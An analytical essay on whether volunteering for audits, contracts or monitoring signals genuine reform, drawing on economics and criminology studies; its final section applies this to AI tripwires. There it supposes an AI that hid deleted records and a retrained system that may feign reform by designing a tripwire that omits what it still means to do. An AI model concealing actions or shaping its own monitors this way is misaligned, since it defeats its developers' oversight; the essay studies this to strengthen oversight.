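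But a disposition to keep one's word is narrower than a set of values, and may be easier to observe. A bank can learn from a borrower's record that he repays his loans without knowing what he wants the money for. Gauthier's two maximisers may have identical desires, so an observer who looked only at their desires couldn't tell them apart. FairBot likewise needs a proof only of what the other program will do, not of its goals.

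Agents can also behave differently when others can read their intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if people could tell which AIs would keep a deal, AIs that were neither consistently honest nor set on cheating would have an incentive to keep it, because nobody would release an AI that was going to break its word.

Kaarel argues that a promise doesn't show that an AI is honourable, since dishonourable AIs would make it too, but that it gives an honourable AI a reason to help humanity. Most honourable AIs would have no particular reason to help if they had not agreed to, so "making a promise is what makes an honorable guy nice to us".

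A promise can work like this between people. Suppose the owner wants the bookkeeper to stay for six months while he trains a replacement, and no contract can hold her. If she hasn't promised, there is a 40% chance that she will stay, whatever sort of person she is. If she promises and is someone who keeps her word, the chance rises to 95%. An owner who thinks it 65% likely that she keeps her word can then expect her to stay with probability

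0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.40 ≈ 0.76

His estimate of her character should remain at 65%, but her promise has nearly doubled the chance that she stays. In this case the promise isn't a signal, nor is it a constraint, because it affects only a person who already cares about keeping promises.

A promise may bind her more if she makes it in her own words. One commenter on *Honorable AI* cites a 2010 experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg in which people who made a bare promise, such as ticking a box, treated their partners no better afterwards. People who made promises in their own words did treat their partners better. This is some evidence that a promise can create a reason to keep it, though the people who wrote their own may have been more trustworthy to begin with.

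The reply helps most when the promise asks for something the agent would not otherwise have done, as with the six months or Kaarel's bargain. It helps much less when the bookkeeper promises not to steal, since she already owed the owner that when she stole from him. Her promise is only as reliable as her disposition to keep it, and the best evidence of that disposition is how she has treated people who relied on her. Kaarel would reject any candidate without a clearly good record of keeping promises, which would rule her out.

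## Do those who volunteer to be bound differ from those who do not?

The owner can't observe the bookkeeper's disposition, but he knows that she offered to open her books. Those who treat accepting a binding as evidence think the offer should count in her favour if sincere agents make such offers more readily than those who are pretending. A defender of the paradox expects both kinds of agent to make such offers about equally often. Researchers can test this by comparing agents that accepted a binding with similar agents that could have accepted one but did not.

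A bookkeeper who has stolen might volunteer to be bound because she has changed, or because she wants to look as if she has. She might also sincerely expect never to steal again, but then steal the next time her rent is due. The owner would have been right to think her sincere when she volunteered, but he would still have lost his money. So even if most volunteers are sincere, he needs to know how often sincere people misjudge what they will do.

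Good behaviour among volunteers doesn't show that they already differed from those who didn't volunteer, because the binding may have caused it. Experiments can separate these explanations, but they have mostly involved students, gym members and bank customers who had no misconduct to make up for. Governments, armed groups and former prisoners are closer to the bookkeeper's situation, but researchers can rarely choose at random which of them to bind.

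### Volunteering in front of an audience

Economists have usually assumed that people who accept a penalty on their future behaviour are worried about temptation, as Strotz's savers were. In *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, Exley and Naecker (2017) tested whether some people do it to impress others. They studied 80 Stanford undergraduates who had signed up for free workshops at the university's public service centre, where many students who book do not turn up.

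Every student who attended received a $15 gift card. One group would get the card even if they stayed away. Students in the other two groups chose how much of the $15 they would lose by staying away, from nothing to the full amount. In the private group, nobody at the centre would learn their choices. In the public group, the programme director, who knew most of the students personally, would see each student's name and choice.

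| | No choice offered | Private choice | Public choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 29 | 31 |
| Chose some penalty | – | 41% | 65% |
| Chose to risk the full $15 | – | 31% | 55% |
| Average penalty chosen | – | $5.17 | $8.87 |
| Attended the workshop | 55% | 52% | 58% |

If there were no real effect, a difference in average penalties this large would occur less than 5% of the time. The evidence that more students chose any penalty at all is slightly weaker. If everyone who would volunteer in private would also volunteer in public, more than a third of the public volunteers put money at risk only because the director would know.

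Volunteering did not predict attendance. Of the 32 students who put money at risk, 17 came to the workshop, and so did 16 of the 28 who risked nothing. The groups are too small to rule out a modest difference, but the penalty by itself should have raised attendance among the volunteers.

The volunteers may have been sincere, even if they wanted to look committed. Students who missed a workshop blamed illness, forgetfulness or a class that ran late. Exley and Naecker suggest that some busy students expected such clashes and chose a penalty to show the centre that they valued the workshop.

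The owner has to accept the bookkeeper's offer, so she can't make it in secret. He therefore can't find out whether she would have wanted the audits if nobody had known about them. Her job depends on his good opinion, whereas the students had little to gain from the director's, so the desire to make a good impression probably affects her choice more than it affected theirs.

### Volunteering by mistake

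In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) enrolled 1,292 members of a gym in the American Midwest and analysed the choices of 1,248 of them. Members were offered either a guaranteed $80 or $80 only if they went to the gym on at least 12 of the next 28 days. The second option can't pay more than the first, so economists would normally conclude that anyone who chooses it wants to push themselves to exercise. About half the members chose it. The share was 64% when the target was 8 days and 32% when it was 16.

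Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only to members who went on 11 days or fewer. Depending on the threshold, between 27% and 34% of members accepted a contract to exercise less. Nearly half of those who had accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the one for fewer visits at the same threshold, though nobody can sensibly want to be held to both.

Few members seem to have misread the questions. Those who expected to go often thought themselves more likely to meet the higher target and less likely to meet the lower one, and only 3.5% failed an attention check. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people value unfamiliar offers inaccurately, or tend to say yes to them. Their main results held up when Brodeur (2024) reran the analysis, which checked the calculations but did not repeat the experiment.

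Another part of the experiment tested whether people volunteer because they know their own weaknesses. Members without a reward expected to make an average of 11.5 visits in four weeks but made only 7.2. A randomly chosen half saw a graph of their past attendance before making their choices. In later waves, they also learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This fuller information made members' forecasts more realistic and made them less likely to accept a contract for more visits. Some had evidently volunteered because they overestimated how often they would go.

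One useful difference between volunteers and other members was that people who had gone to the gym more often in the past were more likely to accept the contracts for more visits, but the gym already had past attendance in its entry records. An observer who can look up an agent's past conduct learns from its offer to be bound only what the record does not show.

In the last wave, some members received the 12-day contract whether or not they had chosen it over a guaranteed $80. The contract raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had chosen it and by 4.0 among those who had not. This fits the view that enforcement is enough, since the constraint seems to have worked about as well on people who did not want it.

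The gym members were deciding about money the researchers had given them, so they may have answered more carelessly than people risking their own savings. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied people who did risk their own. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, John surveyed 913 people in low-income areas and offered about half of them a new savings account. Clients promised to deposit a fixed sum every week or two towards a goal such as school fees, and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they fell three instalments behind.

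Of the 423 people who received the offer, 114 opened an account. Of these, 51 completed their plan and 63 (55%) defaulted. Thirty-five stopped after the opening deposit, and 31 lost everything in their accounts to the penalty.

Bad luck doesn't explain this pattern well. If illnesses and lost jobs had caused most of the defaults, the defaults would have been spread over the life of the plans. Instead, 31% of clients gave up after the first deposit, although people in the area reported emergencies at a rate of only about 3% a week. John thinks many clients had chosen penalties too small to overcome their difficulty in saving. Four in five had picked the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

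To see who had misjudged themselves, John identified people who were less patient about a one-month wait starting now than about the same wait starting a month later. These people then imagined winning ten restaurant meals to use over two years, and said how many they would ideally eat in the first year and how many they would be tempted to eat. A large gap between the two answers suggested that a person recognised their own weakness.

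Impatient people who reported little temptation were more likely to open the account and then default. Those who reported strong temptation tended to decline it, but chose larger penalties when they did accept. Someone who knows herself well may refuse because she sees that the penalty on offer won't keep her from defaulting.

These measures are rough. Clients with little say over household money were also more likely to default, so some may have understood their own habits but not expected their families to object. Still, John's results make a small bond harder to interpret, because a bookkeeper who is feigning reform would offer one, but so might a sincere bookkeeper who overestimates her willpower. The owner should ask for a larger bond in either case, without taking the small one as proof of bad faith.

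Clients seem to have sorted themselves better after trying the account once. When John later let them order it again, 71% of those who had defaulted declined, compared with 35% of those who had completed their plans. As a result, about 65% of the second group of volunteers had completed their first plans, up from 45% of the original volunteers. Living under a binding may correct people's mistakes about themselves, but it gives an agent that is feigning reform no reason to stop.

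### Governments that sign treaties

Governments that accept Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promise not to restrict current-account payments, such as payments for imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that accepting the article made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) raises a difficulty with this finding. Governments may comply because they signed, or the conditions that led them to sign may also have led them to comply.

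When Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for hidden causes of signing, the estimated effect fell to 13 points. Von Stein concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments, and that conditions outsiders could not observe had a notable influence on both signing and compliance.

Researchers estimating whether treaties restrain governments have to correct for this kind of selection, but it is the useful part for an observer who wants to know what sort of government has signed. If von Stein is right, signing did little to bind governments, but other countries could learn something about a government from the fact that it signed.

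Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select governments that expect to comply and constrain them afterwards. Ratification takes political effort, so the governments that sign should mostly be those that expect to comply. If an unforeseen crisis later tempts them to impose restrictions, they try harder than other governments to avoid it because they have a reputation to protect. Some governments may also start complying before they sign, to prepare for joining, so their earlier good conduct would be partly an effect of the treaty.

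Simmons and Hopkins also disputed von Stein's statistics. They argued that the model's estimates were unreliable because it included a variable that almost perfectly predicted which countries had signed. They then reran the model on the assumption that there were no hidden causes. For a country one year past its last restriction, the estimated effect was 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 when the model allowed for hidden causes. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

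For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not. They had 66 signers and 1,634 six-year periods to compare them with, and found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signers. The matched countries had equally long records of recent restrictions and were similar in wealth, trade and other respects. In the year after signing, the signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a plausible range of about 4 to 43. Matching can't remove unmeasured differences, so the estimate may still include some hidden selection.

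Simmons and Hopkins calculated each country's chance of signing using only facts that outsiders could observe. The average was about 43% for the countries that signed and 2% for the others. Countries that had already opened themselves to foreign capital were especially likely to sign. So the signers did differ from other countries, but an observer with the right statistics would have known much of this before they signed. A signature is further evidence of sincerity only if it reflects something outsiders could not observe, and the two studies reach different conclusions about how much it does.

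Even a hidden difference need not be a difference in values. A government with large reserves can afford to let payments flow freely, and its ministers may sign for that reason. Another government may believe in free trade just as firmly but decline because it fears a currency crisis. Similarly, a bookkeeper who has recently inherited money might accept the audits more readily than one in debt, because she no longer needs to steal. The owner could then infer from her acceptance that she is less likely to take the cash, but not that she has repented.

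### Armed groups that give up landmines

Rebel groups are closer to the bookkeeper, because many have used anti-personnel mines, which much of the world condemns, and then promised to stop. Only states can join the Ottawa Convention, the treaty that bans these mines. In 2000, the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call began to offer armed groups a parallel "deed of commitment", under which they renounce the mines and accept monitoring. By the end of 2014, 50 groups in 10 countries had signed.

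Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, modelled why a government or an armed group would sign a ban. Each side is either "nice" (it will keep the ban if it signs) or "mean" (it won't), and only that side knows which it is. In one outcome of the model, a mean government signs and a nice one refuses.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a government gains 7 in reputation by signing and loses 10 on the battlefield by doing without mines. A nice government would lose 20 by breaking the ban and a mean one only 5, allowing for the chance of getting caught. A nice government that signed would keep its word and lose 3 overall, so it refuses. A mean government would sign, keep laying mines and gain 2. The armed group also refuses to sign in this outcome, because it relies too heavily on mines.

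When enforcement is weak, volunteering can be evidence of insincerity. An honest agent intends to keep the terms, so it considers how burdensome they all are, while a dishonest one considers only the consequences of breaking them. If an owner proposed an honour code with frequent, inconvenient duties and hardly any checks, a thief might sign it cheerfully while an honest bookkeeper asked for changes.

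Gleditsch and colleagues examined what groups and governments did in conflicts up to 2009 in the countries where Geneva Call was active. In a simple comparison, armed groups that had signed the deed used mines about as much as groups that had not. But when the researchers modelled the decision to sign together with later mine use, signing reduced the use of mines.

Both results can be true only if the groups that signed would have been more inclined to use mines than the others without the deed. This is plausible, because Geneva Call mainly approached groups that had used them. On this evidence, the deed restrained the groups that signed it, but they were not the groups least attached to mines.

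Governments showed the opposite pattern. Those that joined the Ottawa Convention used fewer mines than those that stayed out, but the difference disappeared once Gleditsch and colleagues accounted for which governments tended to join. Governments that did not use mines were more likely to sign. Signing was therefore evidence that a government did not use mines, though the treaty seems to have changed little.

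These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model, and the data contain few signings by armed groups. The measure of mine use also includes bombs set off by remote control. Even so, the contrast between armed groups and governments is evidence against any general rule about how volunteers differ from those who do not volunteer.

Two armed groups show that a signature can be a poor indicator of changed behaviour. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army signed Geneva Call's deed in 2001, but had already stopped using mines. From 2006, Geneva Call tried unsuccessfully to persuade the Colombian rebel group FARC to sign, but FARC began removing mines in 2015 as part of a peace process.

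The groups that signed also had less to lose. Groups that controlled territory, which mines help to defend, were less likely to sign, while larger groups were more likely to. An agent may find it easy to renounce a method of wrongdoing it no longer needs. If the bookkeeper offers to give up signing cheques, the owner should find out whether the bookkeeper could steal as easily by inventing suppliers.

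### Former prisoners who finish a voluntary programme

Employers face the owner's problem when someone with a criminal record applies for a job. More than two-thirds of people who leave American prisons are rearrested within three years, according to an estimate in the editors' introduction to a special issue of *Criminology & Public Policy* (2012). Some of the rest have given up crime for good and would benefit if employers could recognise them early.

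That issue's lead article, Bushway and Apel's *Signaling Perspective on Employment-Based Reentry Programming* (2012), proposed a new use for voluntary job programmes. Such programmes aim to teach skills that make former prisoners easier to employ and less likely to reoffend. Bushway and Apel argued that the programmes could be valuable even if they had no direct effect on either outcome, because someone who turns up every day and completes one may show an employer that she is motivated to work and has left crime behind. They based this argument on Spence's theory of education as a signal.

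Evaluators of such programmes normally treat the difference between people who finish and people who drop out as a source of error. Bushway's *The Economist in Criminology*, which recounts how the idea developed, treats this difference as information that people with records may be trying to convey. Such a programme doesn't bind anyone, since a person who finishes it and then reoffends faces no extra penalty. It is a sunk cost, like the bookkeeper's course in professional ethics, and can be informative only if people who have not changed are less willing to bear it.

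Suppose that one former prisoner in three will avoid rearrest, and that 60% of this group would complete a programme, compared with 30% of the others. The completion rates are invented. The chance that someone who completes it will avoid rearrest is then

(0.60 × 0.33) ÷ (0.60 × 0.33 + 0.30 × 0.67) ≈ 0.50

For someone who doesn't complete the programme, the chance falls to about 0.22. An employer would have good reason to prefer someone who completed it, although half of those who did would still be arrested again. If completion led to early release, nearly everyone might finish, and the employer would learn little from the certificate.

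Later evidence gives the proposal limited support. *Job-Related Programs for People on Supervision*, a review that discusses signalling as an alternative purpose for job training, reports that the best research has not found that standard programmes consistently improve employment. This doesn't refute Bushway and Apel, who wanted to use completion as a signal whether or not the training improved people. But if employers already gave much weight to completion, the programmes should have helped more people find work, so employers either don't notice the signal or don't trust it.

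Better employment among former prisoners who finish training would not prove that the signal works. *Mixed Signals* (2026) contrasts two explanations of how training might help them find work. It may give them skills that employers want, or completing it may show an ability they already had. To support Bushway and Apel, researchers would have to show that new skills don't fully explain the better employment, and that people who finish also commit fewer crimes.

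Bushway acknowledges that most people still find the idea of signalling disorienting. Correctional staff have heard for years not to "cream skim", or choose the participants most likely to succeed, but under the proposal employers would take advantage of the same kind of selection. Statistical prediction from a person's record is cheaper and faster, but Bushway maintains that nobody can accurately predict who will stop offending. Bushway had partly given up on the idea until Janos Toevs, who had built a prison programme around signalling while serving a sentence, got in touch.

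Completing a programme also depends on more than wanting to reform. A parent who has no wish to return to crime may drop out because she lacks childcare, and a well-organised fraudster may attend every class. The certificate is still direct evidence of reliability, so an employer who mainly needs someone to arrive on time can reasonably use it. But the bookkeeper was probably punctual while she was stealing, so the owner would learn very little from a similar certificate about whether she would steal again.

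## What happens when the binding is lifted

Suppose the owner ends the audits and gives the bookkeeper her bond back. Defenders of the paradox expect her clean record to be a poor guide to her future conduct, since fear of the accountant may have been all that held her back. People who treat accepting a binding as evidence of reform are more hopeful, at least about someone who had a good alternative and chose the audits anyway. She may also have been insincere when she signed and become honest since.

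Researchers have followed several groups of people past the end of a binding. Much of this work is about drink-drivers.

### Drink-drivers and the ignition interlock

An ignition interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's starter. The engine won't start if the device detects too much alcohol on the driver's breath. Like a rule that someone else must sign every transfer, it blocks the offence instead of punishing it.

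The review *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* cites two analyses of pooled studies, which found that interlocks cut reoffending by about 64% while installed. All but one of the evaluations it covers found that the benefit disappeared once the device was removed. If 10 in 100 drivers would reoffend in a year without an interlock, about 4 would reoffend in a year with one, and about 10 in the year after its removal. An older review, *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, describes a seven-year study in which fewer than 3% of drink-drivers reoffended while electronically monitored, but the rate rose when monitoring ended.

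Only 10% to 20% of offenders choose the interlock over a short suspension of their licence, though more accept it when the alternative is house arrest. Drivers who have one may therefore differ from those who don't, and only a randomised trial can rule this out. Maryland has held two, both with drivers who had several alcohol offences. Beck, Rauch and Williams tested a one-year restriction and followed the drivers for another year (*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses*). Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues randomly assigned 1,927 drivers to a two-year restriction or the usual penalties, and followed them for two years after that (*Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers*, 2010).

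CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates such studies, reports that 5.9% of the interlock group and 9.1% of the control group in the earlier trial committed an alcohol-related traffic violation within two years. In the later trial, the interlock group had 32% fewer violations over four years. These totals include the time when the device was in the car, so they could reflect a large early benefit that later disappeared. Blueprints, a registry of prevention programmes, reports that the benefit outlasted the device in both trials. This is hard to reconcile with the review's single exception, so the evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker than the evidence for an immediate one.

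Results look better where drivers also received help with their drinking. The European Transport Safety Council's *Study confirms importance of coupling interlock programmes with rehabilitation courses* (2016) describes research in Florida, where reoffending between 12 and 48 months after removal was 32% lower among drivers who had also followed a programme for alcohol use disorder. Florida required the programme for drivers whose interlock stopped them twice in a row within four hours, so they may have been more likely to reoffend to begin with. The council's *Dutch study confirms effectiveness of alcohol interlock programmes* (2020) reports that 4% of drivers in an interlock rehabilitation scheme were reconvicted within two years, compared with 8% of drivers who faced other sanctions, and that the effect continued after the scheme. Neither report mentions random assignment.

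Unlike an ordinary audit, an interlock also records failed attempts. According to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, the more often the device has stopped someone from starting the car, the more likely that person is to reoffend after its removal. The logs can therefore reveal a difference between two drivers who have both gone a year without an offence. This is an exception to the claim that effective enforcement hides the difference between agents, because people held to the same conduct may still differ in what they try to do.

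The owner could copy the idea with a payment system that refuses any transfer beyond the bookkeeper's authority and logs the refusals. The log would expose someone who gives in to impulse, as people who have been drinking often do, but a patient thief who knew about it would attempt nothing until it was gone.

### Contracts that researchers followed past their end

Few of the drivers had wanted an interlock, but *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) studied people who asked to be bound. A bank in the southern Philippines offered 781 smokers an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months, after which they would take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed would get their money back, and the bank would give the money of those who failed to charity. Eighty-three signed up and committed an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth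 of a month's income. Six months after the first test, the bank gave a second one at a day or two's notice, when nobody had any savings at stake.

| | Passed at 12 months | Did not pass at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at 6 months | 14 | 15 |
| Did not pass at 6 months | 7 | 47 |

Conduct under the contract predicted conduct afterwards. Of the smokers who passed the first test, 48% passed the second six months later, compared with 13% of those who had failed the first. The first result was informative because the contract was weak enough for most people to break it, just as a clean record means more under lax audits than under strict ones. Some of those who passed only the first test may never have quit, since the bank arranged that test up to four weeks ahead and a few days without cigarettes were enough to pass it. Others count as failures only because the bank could not test them.

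The bank's staff had surveyed 2,000 smokers in the street and randomly chosen which of them would receive the offer, so Giné and colleagues could also compare everyone who received it with a control group. At 12 months, about 9% to 15% of the control group passed, depending on how one counts missing people, and the pass rate among those who had received the offer was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher. The 83 clients can't account for this whole difference, because only 21 of them passed at 12 months, and a gain of 3.4 points among the 781 people who received the offer means about 27 extra passes. Perhaps hearing about the contract encouraged some smokers who turned it down, as Giné and colleagues suggest, or perhaps chance enlarged the estimate.

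Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, ran an experiment with 1,000 employees of a large American company. For four weeks, some employees could earn $10 per visit to the company gym, for up to three visits a week. Then the payments stopped, and a random half of this group could stake their own money on a pledge not to go more than 14 days without a visit during the next eight weeks. If they broke the pledge, the money went to charity. The other half received a nearly identical message encouraging them to make the same pledge, but with no stake.

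Before the experiment, about 20% of employees used the gym in a typical week. The payments doubled that share. Over the next two months, attendance was 9 percentage points above the control group's in the group offered a contract, and 3 points above it in the group that was paid but not offered one. From the fourth month to the end of the year, when no contract was in force, the group that had been offered one still attended 25% more than the controls, while the group that had received only payments and encouragement no longer differed clearly from them. In the published study, Royer and colleagues could still detect a change several years later.

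Only about 43 people, or 12% of the employees who could sign a contract, signed one, so a small number of employees probably produced most of the effect. The result is still good evidence that a binding can continue to change behaviour after it ends.

### Habit and earlier values

Chance determined who could sign, so the groups should have started with much the same values. Something that happened after the offer must have caused the difference between them, unless the draw happened to produce unequal groups. The people who kept going to the gym were therefore not necessarily more committed to exercise when they signed.

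Royer and colleagues suggest that a month of payments may have been too short to form a habit, and that the contract kept some people going until they had one. A new member has to find a convenient time, learn the equipment and put up with sore muscles. After three months these difficulties are smaller, so going to the gym may be easier even for someone who cares no more about fitness than before. They also suggest that people learned from the contract how to bind themselves and later did so in other ways.

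Whether a person already wanted to change can also matter. Two smokers who passed the first test and were still abstinent three years later told interviewers that they had been ready to quit and would have stopped eventually without the contract. A third client stayed off cigarettes for about a year and then relapsed. She worked in a bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes, and she had refused them for fear of losing her savings.

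Habit may also help explain why interlocks have less lasting effects. The gym contract got people to practise the behaviour they wanted to keep up, and the smoking contract got them to refuse cigarettes they could have smoked. An interlock requires no such practice. Someone can drink every evening, find that the car won't start, and take a taxi, while learning little about drinking less or planning the journey home. But the smokers and gym users had volunteered, while many of the drivers had accepted the interlock to avoid something worse, so these studies can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of wanting to change.

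The bookkeeper could form useful habits under audit, such as reconciling the accounts every Friday or telling the owner when she is short of money. If she stole on impulse, these habits might keep her honest after the audits end. They would do little to change a thief who is waiting for the audits to end, because she can follow the same routines while still planning to steal. The owner can take honesty that comes from habit into account when he decides whether to end the audits. But it does not prove that she was sincere two years ago, which matters if he is deciding whether she deserved his leniency then.

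### What partners learn from a contract

Laboratory experiments show how observers react when enforcement ends. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan designed the game, described by Stanford Social Innovation Review, in which trust fell sharply once a partner rejected a binding contract. A player who kept the money had $8, while one who entrusted it got back $12 from a fair partner and $4 from an unfair one. If *q* is the chance that the partner is fair, entrusting the money is worth on average

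12*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 8*q*

This is more than $8 only when *q* is above one half.

About 86% of players who never had a contract entrusted their money at the start, and there was no such fall in the third round. They had taken a risk each time, so when their partners treated them well, they had a reason to keep trusting them. The players with contracts had taken no risk in the first two rounds and had learned little about their partners.

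Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that people who cooperate under a binding contract get less credit for it. They suggested non-binding agreements as a remedy, because these set out what each side expects but leave room to show goodwill. Such agreements would suit business partners with clean records better than they would suit the bookkeeper, because the owner already has reason to doubt any of the bookkeeper's promises that aren't enforced.

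*Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* describes a further problem in markets with both honest and dishonest sellers. Enforcement makes buyers less careful, which lets dishonest sellers stay when wary buyers might have driven them out. When enforcement ends, buyers must quickly learn whom to trust or stop buying. Public ratings are a milder form of enforcement that leaves buyers with some risk. In the paper's simulated online markets, ratings, unlike contracts, strengthened people's trust in strangers and their own trustworthiness.

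The owner could likewise audit the large accounts and leave petty cash unchecked, at the risk of an occasional small loss. If the petty cash always balanced, he would have some evidence that the person handling it is honest even when unchecked, which a full audit could not have given him.

### A known end date

The date on which a binding ends also affects who accepts it. On the figures used earlier, a feigning bookkeeper who accepts strict audits gets 40, and one who refuses them gets 55 at another firm, so she refuses. Those figures assumed that the audits would continue for as long as she had the job. Suppose instead that they stop after a year, and that she can then steal 30 without detection. If she values money a year away at nine-tenths of money today, the later theft is worth 27 to her now, and accepting is worth

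40 + 27 = 67

The insincere bookkeeper now accepts, behaves well for a year and then steals. A sincere bookkeeper also accepts, because she still gets 40 here and only 15 elsewhere. The owner therefore learns nothing from the acceptance or the clean year. The next table shows the effect of longer audits, with everything else unchanged.

| Length of the audits | Value today of a theft afterwards | Value of accepting | What the feigning bookkeeper does |
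|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27.0 | 67.0 | Accepts |
| 3 years | 21.9 | 61.9 | Accepts |
| 6 years | 15.9 | 55.9 | Accepts |
| 7 years | 14.3 | 54.3 | Refuses |

The audits would have to last seven years to deter her, or fourteen if she could steal 60 at the end. The gym contract's fixed end date did not create this problem, because an employee who joined had nothing to gain by waiting for the contract to expire.

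The owner might promise never to stop the audits, but he would have a commitment problem of his own. If the promise scared off every thief, he would know that any bookkeeper who accepted was honest, and continuing to audit her would waste money. A thief who foresaw this would accept and wait for him to stop. For acceptance to remain a signal of honesty, the owner has to keep auditing people he believes are honest, and he may need someone else, such as an insurer, to hold him to it.

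### A government that earns back its discretion

*Credible Reforms* (Xandri, 2012) models a more flexible way to end a binding. A government has changed its incentives, perhaps by handing a decision to officials with different aims, and no longer wants to break its promises, but the public isn't sure that the reform has worked. The government therefore has to give up some of the discretion it could have if people were convinced.

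One of Xandri's examples is a tax on investment. People invest first, and the government then decides how much to take. If *π* is the chance that the government has reformed, *r* the tax rate expected from a reformed government and *u* the rate expected from an unreformed one, investors expect to pay

*πr* + (1 − *π*)*u*

Suppose, for illustration, that a reformed government would set a tax rate (*r*) of 10%, an unreformed one would set a rate (*u*) of 50%, and investors put the probability that the government has reformed (*π*) at 0.30. They then expect a rate of 38%. If they will invest only when they expect 25% or less, *π* must be at least 0.625 for the government to attract investment without binding itself. Below that, even a reformed government has to impose a penalty on itself for raising taxes, or nobody will invest.

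The public learns from what the government gives up. Suppose the government chose a policy worth 10 to an unreformed government when another policy was worth 25 to it. An unreformed government would have sacrificed 15, which makes sense only if it expected to gain at least 15 later by being trusted. If trust could never gain it more than 10, no rational unreformed government would have made that choice. A reformed one might have, because it cares about different things and might have given up only 2. From then on, the public can be sure that the reform is real.

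This reasoning requires only that people take the government to be rational, not that anyone know exactly what the public believes or how it will react to surprises. In Xandri's model, the government's reputation sometimes falls before it recovers, but the public is almost certain to be convinced eventually. The chance that the public still has doubts shrinks exponentially over time. A very patient government does nearly as well as if everyone had believed in the reform from the start.

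The model depends on the government keeping some discretion. If its rules prevented every tax increase, even an unreformed government couldn't raise taxes, and the public would learn nothing from its restraint. A binding that leaves some temptation protects people less but can provide the evidence needed to relax it. For the same reason, Maimonides wanted the penitent to be able to sin again.

This is harder to apply to the bookkeeper. Suppose she would lose her job if she stole, and she expects to have sole charge of £30,000 next year, which at her discount rate is worth £27,000 to her today. A rational thief in her position would leave £10,000 alone now, so her doing so is only weak evidence that she has reformed. To get stronger evidence, the owner has to risk more money. He could rule out that she is waiting only by leaving her alone with more than £27,000 now, and more still if her wages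 also give her a reason to wait.

Xandri's government either has reformed or has not, and it always acts rationally. The smoker in the bar fits neither description, because she quit for a year and then started again once the penalty was gone, though her circumstances were otherwise the same. A bookkeeper like her could take a small sum in November after passing up a large one in March.

### Relaxing the audits gradually or without notice

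Giving the bookkeeper a little more responsibility each year limits how much the owner can lose at once. If the sums she handles double every year, a patient thief will wait to steal. If they grow by less than about 11% a year, a thief with the bookkeeper's discount rate gains nothing by waiting for a larger sum, though her wages may still deter her from stealing. The owner therefore learns more from slow increases than from fast ones, and slow increases are also safer.

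The owner could also relax the audits by checking only some months, without telling her which. On the earlier figures, she will steal only if she thinks the chance of detection is below 60%. If he checked slightly more than six months in every ten, chosen at random, she would still have no reason to steal. Because the audits would never end, a thief with a better offer elsewhere would still refuse the job. The owner would save more than a third of the accountant's fee, but he would learn as little from a clean record as he did under full audits.

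If he secretly stopped the audits altogether, he could mistake a year without losses for evidence that she is honest when unwatched. But if she believed that the accountant was still checking, the year would show only that she behaves honestly when she expects audits. Once she found out that they had stopped, nothing would be protecting the money.

Relaxing the binding can go wrong even when it is well designed, and the size of the loss may matter more than its probability. Suppose the audits cost £5,000 a year and a thief would take £40,000 in the first year without them. Stopping the audits saves money on average only if the chance that she is feigning reform is below 12.5%. An owner who is 81% sure of her should keep paying the accountant, because stopping would save £5,000 but lead to an expected loss of £7,600 from theft.

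That calculation assumes that the employer bears the loss himself. If the bookkeeper also manages the staff pension fund, the employer saves the audit fee while his employees risk their savings, so he may relax the audits too soon. Similarly, removing an interlock is convenient for the driver and saves the authorities the work of monitoring, but other people on the road face most of the danger if the driver has not changed. A court that set the removal date with those people in mind would leave the device in place for drivers who were still triggering it.

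## Tripwires for AI systems and for the companies that build them

People who work on AI safety call a device like the ignition interlock a tripwire. If a condition set in advance occurs, it triggers a stop or a stricter safeguard. They use the word both for restraints on an AI system and for restraints on the company that built it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "tripwire" for a diagnostic test that runs on an AI system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down on signs of dangerous activity. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the word for an ability that a future AI model might have, such as being able to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. The company that built a model with that ability has to put strong precautions in place, and hold the model back until those precautions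 are ready. Nothing shuts the model down automatically, and it need not have done anything wrong.

### An AI system that says it has changed

Suppose an AI system that manages a firm's files deleted records it should have kept and hid the deletion. Its developer retrains it. The system now says it would never do this again, and offers to work under a tripwire that will shut it down if it tampers with records. It is sincere if the retraining changed its aims, and feigning if it only learned what its developer wants to hear. The system might design the tripwire, accept one that the developer designed, or not know that one exists.

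A system that designs its own tripwire can leave out whatever it still means to do. If it lists deleting records but not altering them, a year without an alarm is no evidence that it hasn't altered any. However, if the system points out a way of hiding deletions that nobody at the company had thought of, that is some evidence that it has reformed, because a system feigning reform would have less reason to mention it. But a system that knew several such methods could reveal one and still use the others. The developer should therefore add the system's suggestions to its own list of conditions rather than rely on them alone.

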